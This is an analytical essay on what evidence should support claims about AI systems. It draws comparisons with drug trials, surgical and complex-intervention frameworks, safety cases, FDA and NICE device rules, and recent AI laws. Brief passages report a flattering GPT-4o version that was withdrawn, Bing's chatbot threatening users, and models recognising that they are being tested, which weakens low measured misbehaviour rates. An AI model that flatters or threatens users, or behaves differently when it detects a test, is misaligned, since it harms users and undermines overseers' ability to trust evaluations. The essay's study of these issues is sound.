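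Weidinger and colleagues argue that other safety fields matured by developing such practices. Early efforts to make cars safer focused on drivers, through education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept increasing, so attention turned to seatbelts and to how well a car protects people in a crash. European rules later covered the safety of pedestrians and cyclists too. A similar process could improve AI benchmarks. If monitoring shows that AI-written code works but programmers often misunderstand it, benchmark creators can start testing whether the code is easy to read.

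The US road safety agency estimates that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. Weidinger and colleagues note that the campaigner Ralph Nader attributed much of the earlier progress to the enforcement of government standards, including recalls of millions of vehicles and tyres. Testing alone would have achieved much less. This history also comes from fields that succeeded, so it is stronger evidence that evaluation can mature than that AI evaluation will mature.

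### A fixed compound and countless uses

A drug company seeks approval for a specific use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. But people use a general-purpose model to plan meals, draft contracts and discuss their symptoms, and nobody could run a trial of every use. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult enrolled 9,691 patients, so a hundred trials of that size would need almost a million people. That trial tested one use in one network of clinics, and still left it unclear whether patients benefited.

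The best reply is that drugs aren't so self-contained either. London and Kimmelman, whose work Ratti and Zuchowski build on, argue that a molecule helps only as part of an "intervention ensemble", which includes the dose, timing, other treatments, type of patient and the outcome doctors want. Trials explore where a drug stops being useful as well as where it works. Doctors also prescribe outside those limits. In 2006, Radley and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of US prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses.

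On this view, evaluators should test a model together with a task, a group of users and a setting. Ratti and Zuchowski propose recording these in a "learning ensemble", which would cover the intended uses, who can operate the system competently, the data and equipment it relies on, and how its developers measured performance. A hospital could then check whether its circumstances resemble those in which the system was tested.

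This works well for an AI scribe but less well for a general chatbot, because most of a chatbot's uses are untested and there is usually no doctor to judge whether an untested use is sensible. Evaluators can sample real conversations and study the riskiest uses separately, but this gives weaker assurance about any one use than a drug trial does about the use it tests.

### Why expect the same result in the next case?

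If a drug lowers blood pressure in 3,000 people, doctors have reason to expect it to work in others, because human bodies regulate blood pressure in similar ways. There are exceptions, such as clopidogrel, which helps prevent blood clots but works less well in people whose liver enzymes barely activate it.

London points out that doctors often use drugs without knowing how they work, and that trials can establish the benefits anyway. This is a good answer to people who would reject an AI system merely because they can't explain its output, but it is a weaker reason to expect a result to carry over to new cases. Doctors who apply a trial's result to a new patient still rely on that patient resembling the participants, and shared biology makes this likely even when nobody understands the drug.

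Copies of an AI model resemble one another more closely than patients do. *Model Medicine* (2026) notes that researchers can modify one copy and compare it with an identical, unmodified one. A finding about one copy should therefore apply to every other copy with the same settings and inputs, but it may not apply to new kinds of input. For example, a model that reads medical scans may have learned to rely on a mark that one hospital's equipment leaves on its images. If so, every copy will fail where that mark is missing. Findings about users may carry over better to the next model, because its users may still forget to mention a symptom.

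Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes four common sources of support for extending a result to new cases:

- sampling cases from the setting of interest
- deliberately varying features that might change the result
- background knowledge about which differences matter
- repeating the study with other systems or sites, or at other times

Biology gives medicine a large stock of background knowledge. AI evaluators have much less, so they need more of the other three.

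Knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms could fill part of this gap. Suppose a model diagnoses COVID-19 partly from loss of smell. If later variants of the virus cause this symptom less often, the model will become less accurate, and a hospital that knows the model relies on the symptom can anticipate this. But a plausible mechanism can mislead. The heart drugs in the CAST trial suppressed extra heartbeats as intended but increased deaths. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved real documents before answering. Magesh and colleagues, whom Reynolds cites, then found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. So far, understanding a mechanism helps more with choosing tests than with replacing them.

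AI evidence also often lacks the continuity of a drug's development. The compound that patients take after approval is normally the one that researchers tested in the main trials. With AI, a benchmark may test a base model, a trial may test a product built on it, and surveillance may cover a later version. Reynolds argues that even sound studies don't automatically form a chain:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

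To make one inference and then a second based on it, with enough support for the intended use, researchers need to show that both concern the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period, or find evidence that accounts for any differences.

Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of benchmark answers, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 80% of errors in AI drafts. Multiplying 5% by the 20% that lawyers miss suggests that 1% of answers will reach clients with an error. But at a particular firm, the model might make errors in 17% of answers, and lawyers might catch only 30% of them because most are convincing false citations. About 12% of answers would then reach clients with an error, even though both original studies were correct.

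### Users who change the treatment, and quick corrections

Users have much more influence over what a chatbot gives them than patients have over their treatment, though patients do sometimes skip doses. Users choose the questions, argue with the answers and find uses that the developer never planned. Schwartz and Waters call the resulting variation "user entropy" and want evaluators to measure it instead of treating it as noise. Trials can include it by studying many users and reporting how much their results vary. The average effect may still be a poor guide for an organisation whose staff use the tool differently than the trial's participants did.

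Companies can correct software much faster than most medical products. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, more than five years after its US approval, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it.

This is a real advantage, but the total harm also depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. If a fault harms someone in one conversation in a million and a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, it causes harm in 100 of them. If the company takes a month to notice, the fault will have caused harm in about 3,000 conversations, even if the repair takes only an hour. An update can also reach every user at once, whereas doctors usually adopt a new drug gradually. Companies can reduce this risk by releasing updates in stages. They can't recall model weights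 that people have already downloaded. A corrected model is also a new version, which may need new tests.

### Surgery is a closer match than drugs

*Health technology assessment of surgical robots* gives three reasons why the drug pathway often doesn't suit surgery. Results depend on the surgeon's skill, surgeons keep refining new techniques, and strong preferences among surgeons and patients can make randomisation difficult. All three apply to AI tools. METR faced the third problem in its second trial, when programmers were unwilling to work without AI.

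Surgical researchers developed the IDEAL framework to deal with these problems. *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) sets out its five stages, which follow laboratory work and simulations. The last column of the table shows how the stages might apply to an AI scribe.

| IDEAL stage | Main question | Possible study of an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | What is the new treatment, and why do patients need it? | One doctor tries it in a few visits and reports every error |
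| 2a. Development | Is it stable enough for others to reproduce? | A few doctors use it while the developer improves it and records each change |
| 2b. Exploration | What could prevent a successful randomised trial? | Several clinics measure how users learn and agree on the main outcome |
| 3. Assessment | How does it compare with current practice? | Researchers run a randomised trial of a settled version |
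| 4. Long-term study | Are there rare or late harms, or changes in use? | A registry follows versions, uses and outcomes |

Under IDEAL, researchers study changes to the treatment and its users' learning before the main trial. Stage 2b can also prevent a badly designed trial. Hirst and colleagues describe a study of three treatments for uterine fibroids at 20 centres. Complications and short-term recovery differed so much between treatments that doctors were no longer uncertain about them, so neither could serve as the main outcome of a trial. Quality of life after six months was so similar that comparing it would have required an enormous trial. That left recurrence as a question worth testing. A similar study of AI Consult might have shown the Kenyan researchers that it was unlikely to halve treatment failures.

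IDEAL assumes that a procedure eventually becomes stable, but a company may replace a model before a trial of it ends. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* also notes that researchers haven't widely applied the framework and don't always use it appropriately, partly because they have to judge in advance which stage an innovation has reached.

The UK Medical Research Council's framework goes further in allowing a treatment to vary. *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) presents it for use on anything from a new operation to a change in welfare policy. Its four phases are developing or identifying an intervention, testing feasibility, evaluating it and putting it into practice. Researchers can start at any phase and repeat any of them. In each phase, they consider the context,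 the people affected, the main uncertainties, possible refinements, the costs and benefits, and a "programme theory" of how the intervention should work and under what conditions.

For AI Consult, such a theory might be that the tool works only if the model gives good advice, the clinical officer follows it, and the clinic has the recommended drugs. In the Kenyan trial, most of the advice was good but officers often didn't follow it, so training officers better might help more than improving the model.

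The framework also lets researchers standardise what an intervention does instead of its exact form. In the ROMIO surgical trial, researchers agreed on the core components of an operation and used photographs to monitor them. An AI trial could define its intervention as an automated check that a clinician sees before the patient leaves, and allow the model behind it to change. But a new model may make different mistakes, so researchers should decide beforehand which changes are acceptable, for example by requiring a minimum score on a fixed set of cases. They should also say where they expect the tool to fail, because otherwise they could blame the context for any disappointing result.

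DECIDE-AI applies some of these ideas to early studies in which an AI system influences the care of real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents its 27 items, which 151 experts helped to develop. Under the guideline, researchers describe the system's intended use and treat clinicians who use the system as study participants alongside patients. They can make changes during a study if they do so safely and report them. A comparison group is optional, because early studies are usually too small to show whether a system works. The experts left out interpretability because there was no accepted way to measure it, and some doubted that a system's clinical value depends on it. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline, so a badly designed study could still follow it.

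Together, these frameworks can handle much of the variation in versions, users and settings. They don't solve the problem that one system can have countless uses, because researchers still need to define an intervention and its purpose. Even in medicine, researchers have also done little prospective evaluation of the newest systems. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 8,532 registered trials related to AI and reports almost no such evaluation of generative and semi-autonomous systems.

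### Psychological tests and safety cases

Psychological testing is a better comparison for benchmarks than laboratory medicine. A laboratory can measure a substance in blood directly, but a benchmark's creators, like examiners, have to infer an ability from answers. Reynolds draws on a tradition in which validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. A set of medical questions could therefore be valid for measuring recall but not for choosing a chatbot to advise patients.

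*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that psychologists also validate a test on people who represent those it is meant for. A medical licensing exam may therefore mean less for a model than for a doctor. A doctor who passes has usually also learned to question and examine patients, but a model can answer the exam questions without being good at getting symptoms out of a worried person, so researchers need to validate the exam again for models. One way is to check its criterion validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as whether a score correlates with an external measure of the ability. Researchers did this in the Oxford experiment when they compared exam scores with the results of people who used the models, and they found little relation.

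There are far fewer models than people, and many models share training data or methods, so even a good correlation may not hold for the next model. Psychological testing also can't show whether using a model helps anyone, so trials are still necessary.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) shows how one could work for an advanced AI model. Developers start with a claim, such as "the model won't lead to a catastrophe", and list the events that could make it false. For each event, they explain how they control the risk during development, at release and afterwards, and cite the evidence. If they can't remove a danger, they try to make it less likely or less severe. Someone must then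 take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

Safety cases are better than the medical sequence at showing how different kinds of evidence support one decision, and better suited to disasters that nobody can study in a trial. To assess the risk that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, for example, a developer could combine evidence about its training data, tests of the information it can provide, safeguards against harmful requests and monitoring for misuse.

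Feakins and colleagues complain that existing safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on tests around the time of release. They point out that aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. The criticism is fair, but AI developers understand much less than aerospace engineers do about how their design choices affect behaviour, so they have to rely more on testing.

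A safety case can also become paperwork that doesn't make a system safer. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer who looks for dangers the safety case omits can reduce this risk. Even a sound safety case covers only harm, so an AI scribe could have an excellent one and still save doctors no time.

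## How much evidence should be required, and by whom?

Rules should require more evidence when a mistake would cause serious or lasting harm, and less when it would be easy to reverse. Existing rules follow this principle unevenly. General AI laws mostly require documents and incident reports from developers, which reveal little about how their products affect people. Medical regulators require more, but most AI medical devices still reach hospitals without a trial that measured patients' health.

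### 1,357 devices and three trials of patients' health

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. They call these trials prospective, though their table classes four as retrospective. Three trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Another 28 measured a surrogate, typically diagnostic accuracy, and the other three measured outcomes such as workflow. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 enrolled no more than 500 people.

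The true number of trials is probably higher, because the team found registrations through links on the FDA's page for each device, which may not mention a trial that began after the device went on sale. They also didn't search systematically for unregistered studies. The review didn't compare AI devices with other medical devices, so it can't show that AI is a special case.

Many AI medical devices cleared by the FDA have had some clinical testing. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes a review of 903 devices, of which 505 (55.9%) had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 68.6% of devices had a retrospective analysis of clinical data, 8.6% had a formal trial and 22.8% had no clinical testing. Many companies can therefore support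 a claim that their software reads scans accurately, but very few have tested whether patients do better when doctors use it.

### Clearance by similarity

US law doesn't require most makers of AI medical devices to run a clinical trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices from the years up to 2023, of which 668 reached the market through a route called 510(k). The company has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA may ask for test results, but the company usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial.

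A new kind of device with no predicate can take the De Novo route, in which the company shows that the device itself is safe and effective. Only 20 of the 691 devices took this route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence, as approval of a new drug does, and three of the 691 took that route.

The weakness of 510(k) is that small losses can add up. Suppose a reviewer accepts software as equivalent to its predicate when its cancer detection rate is 2 percentage points lower. If the first product finds 90% of cancers and each of five successors is compared only with the one before, the last could find just 80%. The FDA has no fixed margin like this, and newer software is often better. But if nobody showed that the first product helped patients, comparing later products with it doesn't show that they do.

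Evidence of accuracy is enough for some devices. Software that measures a heart chamber on a scan replaces a measurement that doctors already know how to use, so a trial of its effect on deaths would waste money and patients' time. The case for a trial is much stronger when software changes who gets treated.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing AI devices in three phases. Companies would first test a device on existing data from varied patients. Around the time of clearance, they would study it in at least 500 people in routine clinical care. After clearance, they would run trials at several centres with at least 2,000 people, measuring outcomes that matter to patients.

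The last requirement would demand too many participants overall but too few per trial. Applied to all 1,357 devices, it would take about 2.7 million participants. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths only if the fall is large, such as from 10% to 6.5% or from 2% to 0.6%. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult had almost five times as many patients and was still inconclusive. It would make more sense to require fewer trials, reserve them for the devices whose effects are most uncertain, and base each trial's size on how common the outcome is.

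Someone also has to pay for the evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit, so a company gains little from an expensive trial. A competitor may also use the tested device as its predicate and avoid running its own trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues want insurers to tie payment to demonstrated benefit, which would reward companies that run trials.

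### NICE asks for more as the risk rises

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments and technologies are worth paying for. Its evidence standards framework for digital health tools sets requirements according to what a tool does. The 2019 edition worked roughly like this:

| What the tool does | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
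| Helps a service run, with no direct effect on patients | Signs that it is accurate, relevant and acceptable to users |
| Gives information or lets patients and staff communicate | The same, plus reliable content and continuing data on use |
| Helps people change their behaviour or manage a condition | A good observational or quasi-experimental study |
| Treats, diagnoses or actively monitors patients | A good study that tests the tool against a comparison, ideally a randomised trial |

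The 2022 edition of NICE's evidence standards framework covers AI more fully and regroups the functions of digital health tools into three tiers, A to C. NICE considers risk as well as function, and expects stronger evidence if a tool's users are vulnerable or a fault could do serious harm.

Under this approach, a scribe that only drafts notes would need less evidence than AI Consult, which comments on diagnosis and treatment. That seems right, but a tool can be riskier than its function suggests. The scribe in the Davis study was only supposed to record the visit, but it invented an instruction to take aspirin.

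NICE's framework is also less strict than Abulibdeh and colleagues would like. Under the 2019 edition, a company could meet the standard for diagnostic software by showing better diagnostic accuracy, which Abulibdeh and colleagues count as a surrogate. And the framework isn't law, so companies have to meet its standards only when NHS buyers insist on it.

Some hospitals build models for their own use and never sell them. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

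### What general AI laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Article 72* of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. This is the closest that any of these laws comes to post-deployment surveillance, but its purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. A hiring tool could pass every check without anyone knowing whether employers who use it make better or fairer hiring decisions than employers who don't.

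Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that reporting is meant partly to detect risks early, and this low standard of evidence suits that purpose. Providers must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that might hide the cause, which should help investigators replay what happened.

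Incident reports are still a poor way to find harms that show up only when groups are compared. If Polish doctors did miss more growths because they had got used to AI, no one could have seen this in a single examination, so there would have been no incident to report.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until those duties apply, there is little compliance to monitor. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

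The main American state laws cover "frontier" developers, which train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. The evidence in the required documents and reports mostly concerns what a model could do and how the developer guards against it.

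New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require similar documents from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Like SB 53, the act doesn't require evidence of effects on ordinary users.

Illinois goes further on independence by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. An outside auditor can check whether a developer did what its documents describe, and that check is better evidence than the developer's own word. Measuring whether a developer's chatbot leaves users healthier or lonelier would take a different kind of study.

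At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord in September 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work and an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and report to an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. The task force overseeing it has also told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

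In December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract, without producing any evidence. A finished audit would show whether the controls work, but little about how use of the models affects people.

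None of these rules requires a comparison between people who use a system and people who don't. This is partly reasonable for laws on frontier AI, because nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. But it leaves buyers and the regulators of particular fields to judge claims about a system's effects. Medical regulators, at least, are moving towards evidence from real use, for example through the FDA's contract with ECRI. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) finds the same shift in Britain and the EU during 2026, and thinks it will help patients only if governments enforce and fund the monitoring.

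### Should governments wait for better evidence?

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models, and argued that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and 16 colleagues made a related argument that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*: if governments pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks involved should meet a high standard of evidence. A 2025 successor in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, adds that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

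*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard can keep the evidence from appearing. Developers choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A government that acts only on existing evidence will also neglect effects that are much harder to measure.

A system with a good record can still be dangerous. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28%. Counting all 24 successful flights by the whole shuttle fleet lowers that upper limit only to about 12%.

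Industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, 15 years after Doll and Hill had linked smoking to lung cancer. This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence and why, but it doesn't show that the evidence on AI is as strong as the evidence on tobacco was.

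Casper and colleagues make a useful distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with a system, as a ban on an ingredient limits what goes into food. Process regulation limits how they do it, and the paper's food example is the nutrition label. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a label sooner, because a label produces information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. In February 2025, the EU was the only one of the seven jurisdictions they examined that required monitoring reports after release.

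This makes the dispute narrower than it sounds. The 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues also called for monitoring and incident reporting, but Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no particular role in them. They also criticise it for not disclosing five authors' ties to industry, which is a fair complaint but doesn't make the argument wrong. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which consists largely of process rules.

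One objection is that paperwork is a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the big developers have already promised to do much of this work. That answer is convincing for companies with billions in revenue but less so for a start-up with ten staff, which is a good reason for revenue thresholds like New York's. Casper and colleagues also call the harm from some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the risks of AI. But that harm should be compared with only the part of those risks that the paperwork would prevent, and nobody knows how large that part is.

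Reporting rules can also reward developers that don't look for problems. Lawyers already advise companies not to write down dangers, because the records could later be used in court. Required risk assessments and outside audits reduce this problem.

Others, such as the investor Martin Casado, argue for keeping the existing regime until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of other software. Heavy requirements can delay benefits. Suppose a tool would prevent 100 deaths a year, and a rule demands a two-year trial before release. If the tool works, the delay leads to up to 200 preventable deaths. If it has only a 20% chance of working, the expected number is up to 40, and the trial also protects patients from a tool that turns out to kill people, as the heart drugs in CAST did. A staggered rollout can reduce the harm from delay because some hospitals get the tool at once.

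### When is the evidence strong enough to act?

Bradford Hill ended his 1965 lecture on causation by arguing that how much evidence people need depends on what they plan to do with it. He thought slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because a mistaken restriction would do little harm, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people stop smoking.

A simple version of this idea is to act when

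p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the harm is real, H is the size of the harm that acting would prevent, and C is the cost of acting. The probability therefore has to exceed C/H.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that an update has made its AI scribe write wrong doses. If it has, keeping the scribe for another year would do $500,000 of harm. Going without it for a year would cost $100,000 in doctors' time. Removing the scribe is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 100,000/500,000, or 20%, so the hospital should remove it, although it is far from having proof. If removing the scribe prevented only half the harm, because tired doctors also write wrong doses, the threshold would be 40% and the hospital should keep it.

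The hospital can also find out more before deciding. Suppose a $10,000 audit of stored notes would settle the question in a month. If the hospital keeps the scribe during the audit and the harm builds up evenly, the expected cost in thousands of dollars is

10 + 0.3 × (500/12 + 100 × 11/12) = 50.

The hospital pays for the audit whatever the audit finds. It also suffers a month of harm, and then does without the scribe for 11 months, only if the fault is real. The answer changes if the harm comes quickly.

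| Option | Expected cost if harm builds up evenly | Expected cost if 80% of the harm comes in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the scribe | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Remove it for a year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Keep it during the audit, then decide | $50,000 | $158,000 |
| Suspend it during the audit, then decide | $46,000 | $46,000 |

Waiting for data with the scribe switched on works well when harm builds up slowly, but it is the worst of the four options when most of the harm comes early. Suspending the scribe has the smallest downside in both cases because the hospital can switch it back on. This assumes that the audit gives a clear answer. If the harm is too rare for the audit to detect, the hospital learns nothing by waiting a month, and only the first two options are left.

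Publishing a model's weights calls for more evidence than offering the model as a service, because a company can later withdraw the service but not the weights. Laws can be hard to reverse too. Legislators who act on weak evidence can set an expiry date, so that a rule lapses unless new data support it.

Reporting rules need less evidence than bans because they cost less. Suppose a reporting rule costs developers $10 million a year and would prevent 1% of catastrophes that each do $100 billion of damage. The rule is worth having if the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is above 1%. If it would prevent 10% of them, the threshold falls to 0.1%. For a ban that cost $10 billion a year, the yearly chance would have to be at least 10%, even if the ban prevented every catastrophe.

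Narayanan and Kapoor, whose book *AI Snake Oil* is quoted by Casper and colleagues, think that estimating the probability of the most extreme risks isn't meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate predictions. If they are right, nobody can fill in p. The formula can still show how high p would have to be, and sometimes every serious estimate falls on the same side of that threshold. For extreme risks and expensive rules, estimates fall on both sides, so the formula can't settle the argument, and cheap steps that governments can reverse become more attractive.

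People may also disagree because they consider different consequences. A developer bears the losses from a delay but may not bear the harm from a release, which falls on users or strangers. That is the best reason not to let developers alone decide when the evidence for releasing a product is good enough.

### Minimum evidence for each kind of claim

No authority has set a minimum amount of evidence for all four kinds of claim. The table combines what researchers and regulators seem willing to accept, and its last column shows where they disagree. A form such as the BenchmarkCard could help a buyer see which claim a test supports.

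| Claim | Minimum evidence | Who can supply it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A test with checked scoring, stated settings and a margin of error | Developers, with outsiders repeating the test | Some: Raman and colleagues trust coding benchmarks to represent real use, but OpenAI's audits found many faulty tasks in two of them |
| Behaviour rate | A graded sample of real use, with its denominator and the graders' error rates | Whoever holds the logs, with outside checks | Some: Williams and colleagues use replayed conversations to forecast rates before release, but Apollo Research gave little weight to low rates in tests that a model often recognised |
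| Effect | A comparison with similar people who don't use the system, randomised where possible | Independent researchers, with money from developers, buyers or insurers | Strong: the 510(k) route accepts similarity to an earlier device, NICE accepts some non-randomised studies, and Abulibdeh and colleagues want trials that measure patients' health |
| Population | Several years of data on more and less exposed groups, with tests of rival causes | Statistical agencies, and researchers with access to payroll or health records | Strong on when to act: Bommasani and colleagues want a high standard of evidence before highly committal policies, while Casper and colleagues want reporting rules first, to produce the evidence |
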